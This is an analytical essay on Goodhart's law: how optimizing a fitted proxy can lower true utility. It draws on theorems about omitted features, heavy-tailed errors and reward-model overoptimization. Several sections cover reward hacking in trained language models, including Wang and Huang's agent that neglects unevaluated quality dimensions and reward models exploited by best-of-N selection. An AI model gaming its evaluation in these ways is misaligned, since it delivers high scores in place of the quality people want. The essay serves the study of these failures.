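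They also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to increase employment. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. A standard method, which uses fitted predictions both to choose the assignments and to evaluate them, still estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugees had used such methods to estimate gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't prove those gains are false, and after hearing the criticism, one of the research teams produced new estimates that don't rely on fitted predictions. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues reviewed in the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their decisions with fitted predictions.

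### What a harmful pick requires

An optimizer picks an option with very low true utility only if the fitted function overrates that option enough to rank it first and the optimizer can reach it.

If the function rates even one decent option correctly, the optimizer can pick a bad option only if the function overrates it. Suppose an ordinary supper is worth 10 and scores 10. Whatever the optimizer picks must score at least 10, so if the pick is worth −170, the function overrates it by at least 180. Underrating does less damage. If the function underrates only the best supper, the optimizer at worst picks the second best. In a large set of untested options, the function very likely overrates some, because the tested judgements don't settle how it should score them.

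Whether the optimizer can reach an overrated option depends on how it searches. If one menu in a billion is badly overrated, a program that draws 1,000 menus at random has only a one in a million chance of drawing it. Dantzig's program instead used a method that goes straight to an extreme option, however rare such options are. If the calorie limit had been its only constraint, the highest-scoring menu would have been just the food with the most dry weight per calorie, in the largest quantity the limit allowed. Limits can keep the optimizer away from a known mistake, but it may then find another, as Dantzig's program did.

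The third condition is the easiest to overlook, because an overrated option isn't necessarily a bad one. Using a flawed score to choose the best holiday photograph will, at worst, produce a dull one. In Garrabrant's circle, the pick is about average. Food is riskier because people can tolerate many ingredients only in a narrow range of amounts, so a search that moves far outside the usual quantities is likely to find something harmful. Whether the condition holds has to be judged case by case, because the size of the error doesn't determine it.

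An optimizer can pick a terrible option without hostile intent. It compares only scores, so an option's being terrible counts neither for nor against it. Manheim and Garrabrant use a separate category, *adversarial*, for cases in which another agent exploits the score for its own ends, such as a programmer who is paid by the line and writes a script to generate useless code. No one was exploiting the score in Dantzig's program, but that score ignored salt. When a fitted function leaves out something people care about, the highest-scoring options may be the ones that sacrifice it.

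## What happens when the fitted function leaves out something that matters?

Under some assumptions, an optimizer must sacrifice, as far as it can, whatever the fitted function leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this in a simple model of a person who gives a machine an incomplete description of what they want.

In the model, an option is a list of amounts, one for each *feature* the person cares about. Other things equal, the person prefers more of any feature. No feature can go below a fixed minimum. Raising any feature uses more resources, and the optimizer can't choose an option that uses more than a fixed amount. The fitted function depends on only some of the features, and its score goes up with each of those.

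When an affordable option has the highest possible score, every omitted feature is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, lowering it a little would reduce the cost without changing the score, because the function ignores that feature. We could then use the saving to increase a feature that the function includes. The new option would be affordable and score higher, so the original option couldn't have had the highest score.

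This proof doesn't depend on how much the person values the omitted feature, but it does require that the optimizer be able to give up one feature to get more of another. Dantzig's program could give up edibility to fit more dry weight into 1,500 calories. The argument fails if the only way to get more of an included feature also brings more of the omitted one. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer complains that the result depends heavily on assumptions about which quantities increase with which others, and that a casual reader could easily miss this.

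### Trading beauty for happiness

Neth gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can go below 0, and the cost limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before, so the best option splits the cost equally between the two features. Then 2^x = 2^y = 10, so each feature is about 3.32 and the true utility is 6.64.

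Suppose beauty is hard to measure and the fitted function is just x. The option with the highest score then has no beauty at all. Zero beauty still uses 2^0 = 1 of the cost limit, which leaves 2^x = 19, so x is about 4.25, and so is the true utility. The table shows some of the options along the cost limit.

| Beauty | Happiness | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
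| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness. The optimizer gives it up anyway, because any gain in happiness raises the score and the loss of beauty doesn't lower it.

Whether the person ends up worse off depends on where they started. Someone who started with 3 of each, worth 6, loses 1.75. Someone who started with 2 of each, worth 4, gains 0.25, although they would have gained much more with a better function.

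Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system with four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best option sets each feature to 5, for a true utility of 20. If the fitted function adds up only ad revenue and engagement quality, and no feature can go below 0, the optimizer sets those two to 7.07 each and the other two to 0, for a true utility of 14.1. In their simulation, optimizing for any two of the four features eventually left true utility lower than it was at the start.

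### When does the person end up worse off?

Driving a feature to its minimum isn't always bad. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the fitted function is y. The optimizer sets x to zero, which is also the best choice for the person, because a unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x and adds twice as much true utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition that excludes such cases, which Neth calls *Compactness*. For any level of true utility, the options within the cost limit that are worth at least that much must form a closed and bounded set when the features' minimums are ignored. Roughly, if you keep changing an option in any one direction, it must eventually exceed the cost limit or fall below the chosen level of utility. The last example fails because you can keep swapping x for y forever, and each swap makes the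 option better. Under some further assumptions, Compactness holds if the utility each feature adds per unit of cost keeps falling towards zero as the feature grows.

They prove that Compactness holds exactly when, for every incomplete fitted function and any level of utility, maximizing the function eventually pushes true utility below that level, provided the minimum of an omitted feature is low enough. Neth's first example satisfies Compactness. If beauty could fall to −10 instead of stopping at 0, the optimizer would finish with 4.32 units of happiness and a true utility of −5.68. If beauty could fall to −1,000, true utility would end near −996, and happiness would still be about 4.32.

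Neth's first objection to this condition is that it doesn't show that anyone is harmed. The theorem concerns what would happen if the minimum were low enough, and it may not be. The person who starts with 2 units of each feature gains from the optimization even though Compactness holds, because beauty can't go below 0.

The other objection is that Compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If no option can be worse than some level, then every option within the cost limit is at least that good, and without the minimums this set is unbounded. For example, replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all combinations of happiness and beauty in the same order, so the optimizer makes the same choice, but Compactness now fails. A condition meant to identify harmful choices shouldn't depend on which of these functions we use,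 at least when no gambles are involved. Neth adds that there are independent reasons to prefer utility functions with limits, such as the trouble that unlimited functions cause with tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

### Two conditions about balance

Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that every feasible option with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Since the optimizer puts all the omitted features at their minimums, it can't choose any of these options. Its choice therefore causes some regret, though the person may still be better off than before.

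*Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and that every affordable option with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. When both conditions hold, completing the optimization leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. In the happiness example, no affordable option without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for the person who starts at 6 and fails for the one who starts at 4.

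These conditions also assume less about utility. Compactness makes sense only if the utility function is unique except for its zero and unit, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of the options, which can leave some pairs unranked. Minimal Balance depends only on which options are best. Someone can accept either balance condition while doubting that a number can measure how much better one life is than another.

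Minimal Balance is plausible whenever at least one omitted feature is worth spending some of the budget on. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, and thinks a good settlement would give something to at least one person who is absent from the bargaining. But sometimes an omitted feature isn't worth any of the budget. If beauty took up eight times as much of the budget and happiness counted double, the best option within the budget would have no beauty, and maximizing a function that ignored beauty would lead to that same option.

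Actual Balance is a stronger condition, and it is most plausible when life is already tolerable and the function leaves out something vital. It clearly holds for Dantzig, whose ordinary suppers were better than any menu nobody could swallow. It is less likely to hold for someone who is starving. It also comes close to assuming its conclusion. If we already know that the optimizer will drive a feature to its minimum, and we assume that every such option is worse than the present, it follows immediately that the optimizer will make things worse. The NeurIPS reviewer has a similar complaint about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on Compactness, which sounds nearly circular when restated in prose. The balance conditions do give us a question that people can sometimes answer without knowing their full utility function, which is whether they would accept any option that had none of the omitted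 feature.

Neth measures the harm as regret, called *ideal proxy loss*, which is the highest achievable true utility minus the true utility of the optimizer's choice. In the example it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting point minus that of the optimizer's choice. It is 1.75 for the person who starts with 3 of each feature and −0.25 for the one who starts with 2. If it is possible to find and maximize the true utility function by giving up some utility, doing so is better than maximizing x as long as the amount given up is at most 2.40. These comparisons need more than a ranking because they depend on the size of differences in utility.

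### Why ordinary tests miss the omission

Suppose a tester asks the person to compare three options that have 1, 2 and 3 units of both happiness and beauty. The person always prefers the option with more of both, and a function that counts only happiness gives the same ranking. It would match the person's choices on any number of options in which happiness and beauty rise and fall together.

Even a comparison in which the features conflict may not reveal that the fitted function leaves out beauty. Suppose one option has 3 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, worth 5 in total, and another has 2 of happiness and 2.5 of beauty, worth 4.5. The person prefers the first option because its extra happiness outweighs its lack of beauty relative to the second. The fitted function also ranks the first option higher, because it has more happiness. The function gives a wrong answer only if the option with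 less happiness has enough extra beauty to outweigh the difference.

Options that offer more of the measured feature but less of the omitted one can be rare in ordinary life. Neth imagines a university department that counts publications as a measure of research success. While nobody rewards the department for the count, the people who publish more might well be the ones who discover more. Once the department maximizes the count, staff can publish more by writing variations of the same paper. Because their time is limited, this leaves less of it for discovery, so more publications no longer go with more discoveries.

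Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how much such a separation matters. They used pairs of AI answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. The better answer in each pair was the one with the higher weighted score, with truthfulness counting for one quarter and following instructions for three quarters. They trained reward models on the texts and on which answer was better, but not on the two scores, and varied how strongly the scores were correlated in the training data. Then they tested the models on new pairs.

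Tests on new pairs that resembled the training data barely revealed the effect of the correlation. Accuracy was 69.3% for models trained with no correlation and 67.6% for those trained with a correlation of 0.9. When the two scores tended to move in opposite directions in the new pairs, accuracy was 64.5% for the models trained with no correlation and 57.8% for those trained with a correlation of 0.9, not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve.

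The texts contained evidence about both features, so these models hadn't exactly omitted one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that enough data would in principle separate the two unless they were perfectly correlated.

### Misjudged weights

A function can also include everything that matters but get the trade-offs wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) counts both omitted requirements and wrongly assessed ones as errors in a proxy. Pan and colleagues (2022), as reported in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), also classify "misweighting" as a separate type of error.

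In Neth's example, suppose the fitted function is 2x + y, which counts happiness twice as much as beauty. The optimizer picks 3.74 units of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, for a true utility of 6.47 and a regret of only 0.17. If happiness counts ten times as much as beauty, the regret is 1.60. Once it counts 19 times as much, the optimizer picks no beauty at all, just as if the function had left it out. Omitting beauty is the extreme case of giving it too little weight, and a moderately wrong weight does much less harm here.

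That depends on how badly people need each feature. Imagine a shopper who divides a household's budget among several goods. The household's true utility is

Σ c_j ln f_j,

where f_j is the share of the budget that goes to good j, and the weights c_j are positive and add up to 1. The best plan is to spend a share c_j on each good. A shopper who has estimated the weights as ĉ_j, also adding up to 1, spends ĉ_j instead. The regret is then

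Σ c_j ln(c_j/ĉ_j),

which is the KL divergence between the true weights and the estimated ones. If two goods matter equally and the shopper weights them two thirds and one third, the regret is 0.06. With weights of 99% and 1% it is 1.61, and as the smaller weight approaches zero the regret grows without limit, because a household with none of a necessary good is infinitely badly off.

Simulations of this problem drew households and errors at random and compared plans for dividing the budget. When about two thirds of the estimated weights were within a factor of 2.7 of the truth, plans with higher scores were better on average across the whole range of scores. When about two thirds were only within a factor of 20, average true utility rose with the score up to about the 95th percentile and then dropped sharply, so picking a plan at the 95th percentile was better than picking the one with the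 highest score. The drop was larger when there were few goods and when they were about equally valuable.

In a related simulation, the optimizer inferred a function of five quantities from a slightly unreliable ranking of 20 examples, then used it to score 1,000 new options. Over 100 runs, the top-scoring option was truly in the best tenth about a quarter of the time and in the worst fifth about as often. A random pick would be in the worst fifth 20% of the time. With only 100 runs, that difference could be chance, but picking the top-scoring option gave little protection against a bad choice.

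An optimizer behaves less drastically when it is guided partly by the true objective. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) study an AI agent that divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality. Its behaviour depends partly on an evaluation that misses some dimensions and partly on what its designer wants. They prove that the agent never puts too much effort into a dimension that the evaluation misses, and usually puts in too little. It also neglects some dimensions that the evaluation covers but underweights. If the first bit of effort on every dimension is productive enough, the agent abandons none of them, but otherwise it may abandon some.

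Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, but the resulting loss can be small. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one. If the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the designer's real objective, it puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated dimension, and total quality is about 5% lower than with an equal split. If it follows the evaluation alone, it puts all its effort into that dimension, and total quality is 29% lower than with an equal split.

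### Does true utility have to fall?

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong separates two claims. The first, which is true by definition, is that maximizing a fitted function can't raise true utility more than maximizing true utility itself would. The second is that when someone maximizes the fitted function hard enough, true utility starts to lag behind it and eventually falls. The second claim isn't true by definition, and for some pairs of functions the opposite happens.

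We can construct such a pair by subtracting the original true utility from twice the fitted function. In the soup example, where the fitted function was x and the true utility was 30 − 2x beyond 10 teaspoons of salt, the new function is x up to 10 and 4x − 30 after that. A person with this utility function would give the same 55 answers as before, but would value 100 teaspoons at 370 instead of −170, so they would be very happy with an optimizer that added as much salt as it could.

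Some readers of Armstrong's post regard this as cheating, because the new utility function has the fitted function built into it and nobody's wishes come about that way. One of them argues that a correlation among familiar options is no reason to expect one among very unfamiliar options, so by default true utility should fall back towards its average. Armstrong replies that the two candidates for true utility are almost equally hard to define and match the fitted function equally well. If we expect the salt to be a disaster rather than a delight, it must be because of something we know about people, and in the case of soup we obviously do know it.

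The result depends heavily on how a person's utility combines the features. In the next table, the cost limit is still 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, the person starts with 3 of each feature, and the optimizer maximizes x.

| True utility | At the start | Best available | After maximizing x |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger of x and y | 3 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| x² + y | 12 | 18.4 | 18.0 |
| x + y | 6 | 6.64 | 4.25 |
| The smaller of x and y | 3 | 3.32 | 0 |

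If the fitted function counts happiness but ignores beauty, someone who needs only one of the two, and doesn't mind which, still gets the best possible result. Someone for whom happiness has increasing returns loses little. Someone whose utility is the smaller of the two amounts loses everything, because no amount of happiness makes up for having no beauty.

Decline therefore follows if people care about several things that compete for limited resources, and if plenty of one does little to make up for having none of another. These assumptions fit food very well, since nobody can live on protein without water. They also fit much else that people care about, but they are empirical claims and may hold for only some features. Armstrong notes that the result also depends on which features we choose. If each feature in the function already measures the weakest of several simpler things, a high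 score requires some of all of them, which leaves less to sacrifice.

### How soon does the harm start?

All these theorems describe the end of the search. Neth emphasizes that we can't infer from them how quickly the optimizer reaches that end without more assumptions about how it moves through the options. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point beyond which more optimization lowers true utility the *hacking threshold*, and the model doesn't determine where that point is.

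In the happiness example, an optimizer that starts with 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty, and moves along the cost limit, raises true utility from 6 to 6.64 before it starts to lower it. If it starts with 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, also worth 6, it lowers true utility from the first step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of the first case. Small enough improvements in the score also improve true utility if the fitted function includes the features that currently add the most utility per unit of cost and values them correctly, and if the optimizer reduces omitted features only when that increases included ones. Without the last condition, an optimizer could remove all the beauty before gaining any happiness, and still end up at the same option.

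## How large and how common must the errors be before optimization does harm?

Suppose the true utilities of the available options follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The fitted function scores almost every option at its true utility, but it overrates one in 10,000, chosen at random, by 100. The overrated options outscore all the others, so the optimizer picks one whenever its search includes any.

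In a second version of the example, the overrated options are also terrible, with true utilities that follow a bell curve centered on −10 instead of 0. The table shows the average true utility of the pick in both versions.

| Options searched | Chance that the search includes an overrated option | Pick's true utility if overrated options are otherwise ordinary | Pick's true utility if overrated options are worth about −10 |
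|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.6 | −4.7 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.9 | −8.6 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1.5 | −8.5 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 2.5 | −7.5 |

In the first version, the harm is mild and temporary. A search of 30,000 options usually includes a few overrated ones, and the pick is only somewhat better than a random option. A search of a million includes about 100 overrated options. The function overrates them all by the same amount, so it still ranks them correctly against each other, and the optimizer picks the best of the 100, which is worth 2.5. The best of the million options is worth about 4.9.

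In the second version, the harm lasts. The optimizer still picks the best of the overrated options, but it would have to search nearly 10^27 options before its pick was as good as a randomly chosen option.

In either version, a tester who checks 1,000 random options has a 90% chance of missing the flaw, and the function ranks at least 99.98% of random pairs correctly.

The frequency of the errors determines how large a search must be before they matter, and their size limits the damage. If a function never underrates anything, regret can't exceed its largest overrating, because the chosen option must score at least as high as the best one. Suppose the function in the first version overrated options by 2 instead of 100. In a search of 10,000, a given overrated option would score highest only about 4% of the time, and even then the regret would be at most 2.

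Worse options need larger errors to be chosen. An overrating of 10 is enough to put an ordinary option first in any of these searches, so raising it to 100 changes almost nothing in the first version. In the second version, an option worth −10 and overrated by 10 scores about 0, so the optimizer doesn't choose it.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general limit on the effect of rare errors when true utility lies in a fixed range. Suppose two fitted functions are equally good guides to true utility except among the top-scoring fraction δ of options. If each function is used to pick the best of N options, the average true utility of their picks can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of that range. For a δ of 1 in 10,000, this limit is 1% of the range at N = 100 and 63% at N = 10,000, the same figures as in the table's second column. A flaw in the top δ therefore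 has little effect on the average result until N approaches 1/δ.

### Light and heavy tails

Real errors vary in size, so we need to know how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. An error has a *light tail* if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks at least as fast as some exponential e^(−tx), where t is positive. It has a *heavy tail* if that chance shrinks more slowly than every such exponential.

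The bell curve has a light tail, so with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of an error above 10 is about 8 × 10^−24. Large errors are more common under a *power law*, which has a heavy tail. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, one error in 1,000 exceeds 10, and one in eight of those exceeds 20.

The difference matters because a high score can come from high true utility or from a large error. Suppose true utility follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When errors follow the same bell curve, half of a high score is true utility on average, as we saw earlier. When errors follow the power law and are independent of true utility, an option scoring 5 has an average true utility of about 1.1, one scoring 10 about 0.4, and one scoring 100 about 0.04. The higher the score, the more likely one huge error produced it. As scores keep rising, average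 true utility approaches 0, which is the average from picking options at random.

In the opening example, no error exceeds 100, so the tail is technically light, which is why the pick eventually recovers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that scores on any finite set of options have a maximum, so such scores can't be strictly heavy-tailed either. For practical purposes, they count a distribution as heavy-tailed if it includes large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range.

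Their main theorem concerns a common precaution in training AI systems, penalizing KL divergence from the system's original behaviour. If the scores of that original behaviour have a heavy tail, then for any average score, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some behaviour achieves that average while staying within that divergence.

Such a system behaves as before nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an option with an enormous score. Under the power law above, one option in t³ scores more than t, and these options have an average score of 1.5t. If the system instead produces them with probability 10/t, they add about 15 to the overall average, whatever t is. The KL divergence is about 0.02 nats when t = 10,000 and about 0.0003 nats when t = 1,000,000. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 15 would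 take at least 112.5 nats.

If true utility has a light tail, such a small change in behaviour can hardly raise its average. The score then rises without limit while true utility ends up no higher than before training. Kwa and colleagues stress that this is one family of high-scoring behaviours, and that training may produce other behaviours instead. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports experiments with artificially heavy-tailed scores and a KL penalty, in which quality first rose with the score and then fell.

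Unlike this theorem, its reassuring counterpart assumes that errors are independent of true utility. Under that assumption, if both have light tails and true utility has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice, and report that the obvious ways of weakening the assumption make the result false. In the second version of the opening example, every error is 0 or 100, but dependence does damage because all the errors of 100 belong to terrible options.

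They also measured the tails of two reward models' score distributions. The scores that a model based on Pythia 1.4B gave to random strings of text looked roughly bell-shaped, as did the scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify, but on balance consistent with a light tail.

Random samples rarely include extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings that Starling would score very highly. The best one they found scored only about two points higher than ordinary text, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. Producing it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the error is light-tailed but don't prove it, because the researchers couldn't search all of the more than 10^2000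 possible strings and they measured the tail of the score, not of the error itself.

### Benign, weak and strong

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify outcomes by the correlation between score and true utility among the top-scoring options. As selection gets stricter, this correlation may fade to zero (the *weak* case) or become negative (the *strong* case).

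Majka and El-Mhamdi changed the definitions in 2025 to take account of average true utility. In their *benign* case, the correlation fades to zero but average true utility still approaches its maximum. In their weak case, the average stays below some level short of the maximum. In their strong case, it falls to the minimum. The two sets of definitions can give the same situation different names:

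| True utility | Error | Average true utility under stricter selection | 2024 name | 2025 name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve with less spread | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to 0.5 | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, and larger for worse options | Falls to 0, the minimum | (not studied) | Strong |

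In the first three rows, the errors are independent of true utility. In the second row, true utility levels off at a lower value when the errors are larger, at about 0.90 if they average 0.1 and about 0.58 if they average 1. Searching beyond that point neither raises nor lowers true utility.

With the power law in the third row, further searching does harm. An option with low true utility needs a larger error to pass a high threshold. Under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot the threshold, so among the options that pass, the worse ones tend to score higher. The average true utility of the chosen option eventually falls back to 0.5, the same as for a random pick, so the optimizer loses everything it gained.

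For small errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting more strictly than the top 49% may be unwise if score and true utility have an overall correlation of 0.9. The limit is the top 14% at a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits change with the distributions of true utility and error. When true utility also follows a power law, harm can begin at much stricter selection, and if its tail is heavier than the error's, stricter selection keeps raising true utility. With log-normal errors, their computations suggest that true utility rises, falls, and then rises to a new high as selection becomes stricter, though they warn that those numbers may be unreliable.

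Optimization can do worse than random choice only if the errors depend on true utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true utility, but have heavier tails for worse options. As selection gets stricter, the average true utility of the selected options falls without limit. A tester who measured only the average and variance of the errors at each level would not detect the difference in tails.

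A lighter tail isn't always safer. In the table's last row, Majka and El-Mhamdi assign the largest errors to the options with the lowest true utility. With one heavy-tailed error, options scoring above 100 have an average true utility of about 1/10,000. With another whose tail is lighter but still heavy, the average is about 1/100,000,000. Extreme errors are rarer in the second case, so only options with even lower true utility have them.

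Bell-shaped errors can also make optimization do worse than a random choice if their spread depends on true utility, as in Yudkowsky's example of five good options and five unreliable bad ones. Gui and colleagues prove that when true utility is bounded and errors are most widely spread at a single level of it, a large enough search ends up at that level. They simulated six cases in which worse options had more variable errors. In four of them, the chosen option's true utility clearly declined at some point as the search grew to 512 options, and in the worst case it ended below that of the average option. One function that failed in this way still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

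### Is strong failure the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply these results to general-purpose AI in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that people's goals are too vague to write down in full, so any training objective will differ from them, and the difference can grow along every dimension the objective leaves unconstrained. In what they call the strong case, the correlation between the objective and true utility turns negative and true utility starts to fall. Avoiding this would require the error to have a thinner tail than true utility, which they think is unlikely. They conclude that the strong case is a "plausible default" under continued optimization.

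The results Maier and colleagues cite don't establish that requirement. In the table's second row, true utility can't exceed 1 and the exponential errors have a thicker tail, yet true utility only levels off. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover specific families of distributions.

The shape of the error's tail depends on how the individual mistakes combine, which we can't infer from the number of unconstrained dimensions. The error tends towards a bell curve if it is the sum of many small independent mistakes, but towards a heavy-tailed log-normal distribution if the mistakes multiply.

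There are some reasons to expect heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues mention that financial returns have them, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback between an algorithm and its users can create them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a simulated recommendation system whose designers underestimate how far past recommendations shift a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, estimated and actual satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The best version reached an actual satisfaction of 56,539, but the version with the highest estimate reached only 986. The formula for satisfaction exaggerates this contrast, because an exact match to the user's taste scores about 1,000 times as high as a miss by 0.1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence.

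Maier and colleagues make a better argument when they observe that nobody can measure the tail of an error without knowing the true utility. This means we can't rule out the strong case in advance, but it doesn't show that the strong case is usual. Their conclusion that developers should limit optimization could still be reasonable if the possible losses are large enough.

### What happens in trained systems

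Most later work builds on a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

They set the gold score of unselected answers at zero and measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two simple curves fitted the average gold score:

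- best-of-N sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly it later bends down. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The second returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the first curve to searches of up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results of searches of up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

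Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful under more optimization. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers made surprisingly little difference. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence whether that model had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters.

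Some newer methods train a system directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too when GPT-4's preferences are used to measure quality.

A reward model's average accuracy doesn't show which answers it scores accurately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Chasing the Tail* that after training with a KL penalty, errors among the best answers matter far more than errors among the worst. In their model, both quality and score are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and training multiplies the probability of an answer with score r by a factor proportional to e^(r/b), where b is the strength of the penalty. With b = 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of answers ends up with 63% of the probability and the bottom half with less than 1%, so a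 function that ranked the bottom half backwards would barely change the average quality of answers after training.

They then tested *rubrics*, checklists that an AI model uses to grade answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the quality of the answers. The rubrics agreed with its judgments on 66% to 70% of pairs of answers from a weak model, but on only 40% to 49% of pairs from a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, and two good answers can easily satisfy the same items on a checklist, so the lower figures don't mean that the rubrics did worse than a coin toss. But a tie doesn't help the optimizer choose between two answers.

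Comparing several pairs of excellent answers and adding whatever distinguished them to the rubrics made the rubrics better training targets. On medical questions, a system trained on the original rubrics beat a fixed competitor 21.7% of the time, while a system trained on the improved rubrics beat it 34.4% of the time. In longer training runs, quality peaked early and then dropped rapidly under the original rubrics, but held up much longer before declining under the improved ones.

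Gui and colleagues looked directly at the top of the ranking. In best-of-N sampling, the pick's average true utility depends only on a curve Q(u), the average true utility of options at percentile u of the score:

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

With N = 64, nearly half the weight falls on the top 1% of scores. If Q never falls as u increases, then V never falls as N increases. If Q rises and then falls, V can turn downward at most once. A larger search can therefore do harm only if, somewhere in the ranking, higher-scoring options are worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

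They applied this to public data in which 13 trained reward models had scored 32 answers to each question across five kinds of task. The data included whether each answer was correct. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct at least as often as answers overall. The other six all involved the same set of programming problems.

The harm began very early there. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked when the model chose between two, and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose from 32. With three other reward models, choosing from any larger number was worse than taking a random program. With 32 programs to choose from, the losses were 7.6 points for Nemotron-340B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 17.1 for InternLM2-7B.

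The Starling result is a reason not to rely on the tail of the score alone, since Kwa and colleagues had found roughly bell-shaped scores in a Starling model of the same size. When Gui and colleagues used the spread of the top scores to predict where a smaller search would do better, their predictions were no more accurate than guessing. The spread measures how extreme the top scores are, but not whether the answers that receive them are good.

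Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures almost as well as the paper's own measure of the top of the ranking. The two scored 0.97 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Although a function can in theory pass a test on random pairs and fail at the top, the reward models that failed here were mostly bad at ranking in general. That is encouraging for testers, but the searches covered only 32 answers, too few to reveal rare flaws such as the one in 10,000.

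Gui and colleagues also generated 256 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. None of the four reward models showed a clear decline in the share of correct picks when given both the question and the answer. When given only the answers, one model's share peaked at four answers and fell by 6 points by 256. This decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the missing question, so an unfamiliar input format may have caused it. In their simulations, one heavy-tailed error produced no decline up to 512 options, although their theory shows that a decline must come eventually. A curve that is still rising at the end of an experiment could therefore still fall later.

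These results fit poorly with the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which describes the exploitation of flawed scores as an inevitable consequence of compressing human goals into simple ones. Compression doesn't have to distort the top of the ranking, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that a score's imperfection doesn't by itself determine whether quality will fall. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors that affect training can even help, and criticizes ranking accuracy for treating every wrong ranking as equally harmful.

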